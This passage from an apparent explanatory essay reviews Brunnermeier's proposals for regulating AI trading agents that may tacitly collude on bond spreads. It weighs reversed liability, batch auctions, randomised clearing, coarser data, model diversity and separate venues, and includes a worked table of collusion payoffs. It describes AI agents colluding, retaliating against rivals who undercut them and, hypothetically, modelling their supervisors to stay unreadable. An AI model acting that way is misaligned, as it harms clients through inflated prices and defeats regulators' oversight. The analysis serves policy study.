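Brunnermeier's main example is the second game of the March 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Professional commentators initially thought AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was a mistake, but it proved to be strong and contributed to the program's win. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators had worked out the move's logic.

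The commentators could see the whole board, the rules were fixed, and the result of the game gave them reason to reconsider the move. A market supervisor lacks these advantages, and has no comparable result to prompt a second look at a wide spread.

An unreadable system does not necessarily create asymmetric understanding. A program that trades erratically cannot predict anyone else, and two agents may be equally unable to predict each other. Dou and colleagues' Q-learners are a poor example of asymmetric understanding because a person could look up their whole strategy in a table. A better example would be a future unreadable agent that models its supervisors well.

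Brunnermeier says he is studying "extreme scenarios" and does not claim that markets have reached this point. He describes his policy ideas as speculative and thinks AI's advantages probably outweigh the risks he discusses. His paper contains no estimates of what the proposals would achieve or cost, so they are best read as options to test.

### Liability for outcomes

One of those options is to "flip the burden of proof and attach liability to outcomes". If a regulator showed that a bond's spread had stayed at 0.10 when normal costs could support 0.04, Bank A would have to show that its agent had reached the wider spread independently.

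This would make coordination riskier for the firm even if nobody could find a message, and would give the manager responsible for the agent a reason to test it before a regulator asked. The defence could include a regret audit and tests in which the agent faces different quotes from Bank B.

Reversing the burden of proof would force innocent firms to defend themselves for behaving alike. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 pairs of dealers are coordinating, and a screen detects 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would flag 16 guilty pairs and 98 innocent ones. At present, the regulator would need more evidence to prove a case against any of these pairs. With the burden reversed, all 98 innocent pairs would have to prove that they had not coordinated, and some might fail because they cannot read their own agents either.

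Dealers would probably respond by leaving the markets where they are most likely to be accused. In a thinly traded bond with three dealers, wide and similar spreads are normal because each dealer may have to hold the bond for weeks. If one of them left, clients would find it harder to trade and might pay more than they had under the suspected collusion. A narrower rule could reverse the burden of proof only after a test shows that the agent retaliates against a particular rival. That would protect more innocent firms but miss restraint that involves no retaliation.

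### Slower and less certain retaliation

Brunnermeier also proposes three changes to trading itself, all of which make it harder for agents to see who stopped colluding and to respond quickly. Dou and colleagues' quiet market shows why that matters. An agent that stops colluding gains about 7 in each period until its rival notices, then loses about 7 in each period of competitive trading that follows. If this punishment lasts two periods, the agent loses about 14 during it.

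| Periods before the rival responds | Gain from breaking ranks | Loss from punishment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 | −7 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 14 | +7 |

With a delay of three periods, an agent can profit by abandoning coordination. The agents could deter this again by punishing each other for longer, so a delay makes coordination harder but does not rule it out.

In a **frequent batch auction**, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps one second, and then fills them all at a single price. If Bank A offers a better price in one auction, Bank B cannot retaliate until the next. However, news that arrives just after an auction does not affect the traded price until the following one, and a dealer might be unable to hedge in the meantime. A one-second delay matters little to a pension fund but could be expensive for a dealer that trades the same risk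 on several venues.

**Randomised clearing times.** If an auction always closes on the second, an agent can watch any displayed orders and respond just before the close. Varying the closing time between, say, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds makes this unreliable, but it also makes it harder for an honest firm to buy a bond and sell the matching future at the same time. The firm would probably widen its quotes to cover the risk of completing only one of the trades.

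An exchange could make its public data less informative by grouping trades, rounding their sizes or delaying publication, so that rivals cannot identify who undercut them. Experiments give this some support. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from their agents' information, the price triggers disappeared. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also found that collusive outcomes depend strongly on the information that algorithms use to set prices. It studied a product market, and it treats the result as support for limits on transparency and on the data that algorithms can use.

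However, less data would also make prices less accurate for honest traders. Small investors would probably suffer most, since large dealers learn a lot from their own clients' orders. Less data might not even reduce excess profits, because blurred prices might encourage the over-pruning that kept profits high in Dou and colleagues' noisiest markets.

Coarser data would also reduce outside scrutiny. Christie and Schultz discovered the missing odd eighths by counting individual Nasdaq quotes, which they could not have done with rounded or grouped data. The regulator should therefore keep the full records even if the public no longer sees them, and give independent researchers access after a delay.

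### Different models and separate venues

Similar agents may settle on the same behaviour more easily, so Brunnermeier suggests that regulators require firms to use a variety of AI architectures. Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this in simulated auctions, where agents built on the same language model made related bids even with different instructions, while agents built on different models did not. In the match described earlier, a Q-learner and a language model also failed to cooperate. But when Agrawal and colleagues mixed sellers from two developers, buyers did not clearly benefit.

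A diversity rule would also prevent some firms from using the model they thought was best. If that made their forecasts worse, prices would become less accurate. The regulator would have to decide how different two models must be, which is difficult when suppliers keep their designs secret. Brunnermeier himself is unsure that AI makes traders more alike, noting that human Go players became more creative after learning from programs.

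His most drastic proposal is to divide the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If agents on the fast venue malfunctioned, people could still trade on the slow one, and they would keep the skills to do so.

Separate venues would do less about collusion. Agents on the fast venue could still coordinate with each other, although clients could compare prices on the two venues and move to the slow one if the gap became too large. The threat of leaving would be credible only if the slow venue had enough liquidity.

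Brunnermeier acknowledges that a single market provides the most liquidity. Suppose sellers offer €10 million of a bond close to the current price, and €2 million of that moves to the slow venue. A fund that wants to buy €4 million there would have to pay more, wait or use the AI venue. Prices on the two venues could also diverge unless somebody traded between them, and the firms best equipped to do that use algorithms.

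The slow venue would need a way to keep AI out. Brunnermeier expects some traders to be "AI-centaurs", people who work closely with AI. An exchange can't tell from an order whether a person or an AI chose it. A speed limit would be much easier to enforce than a ban on AI, but a slow agent can keep a spread at 0.10 as well as a fast one can.
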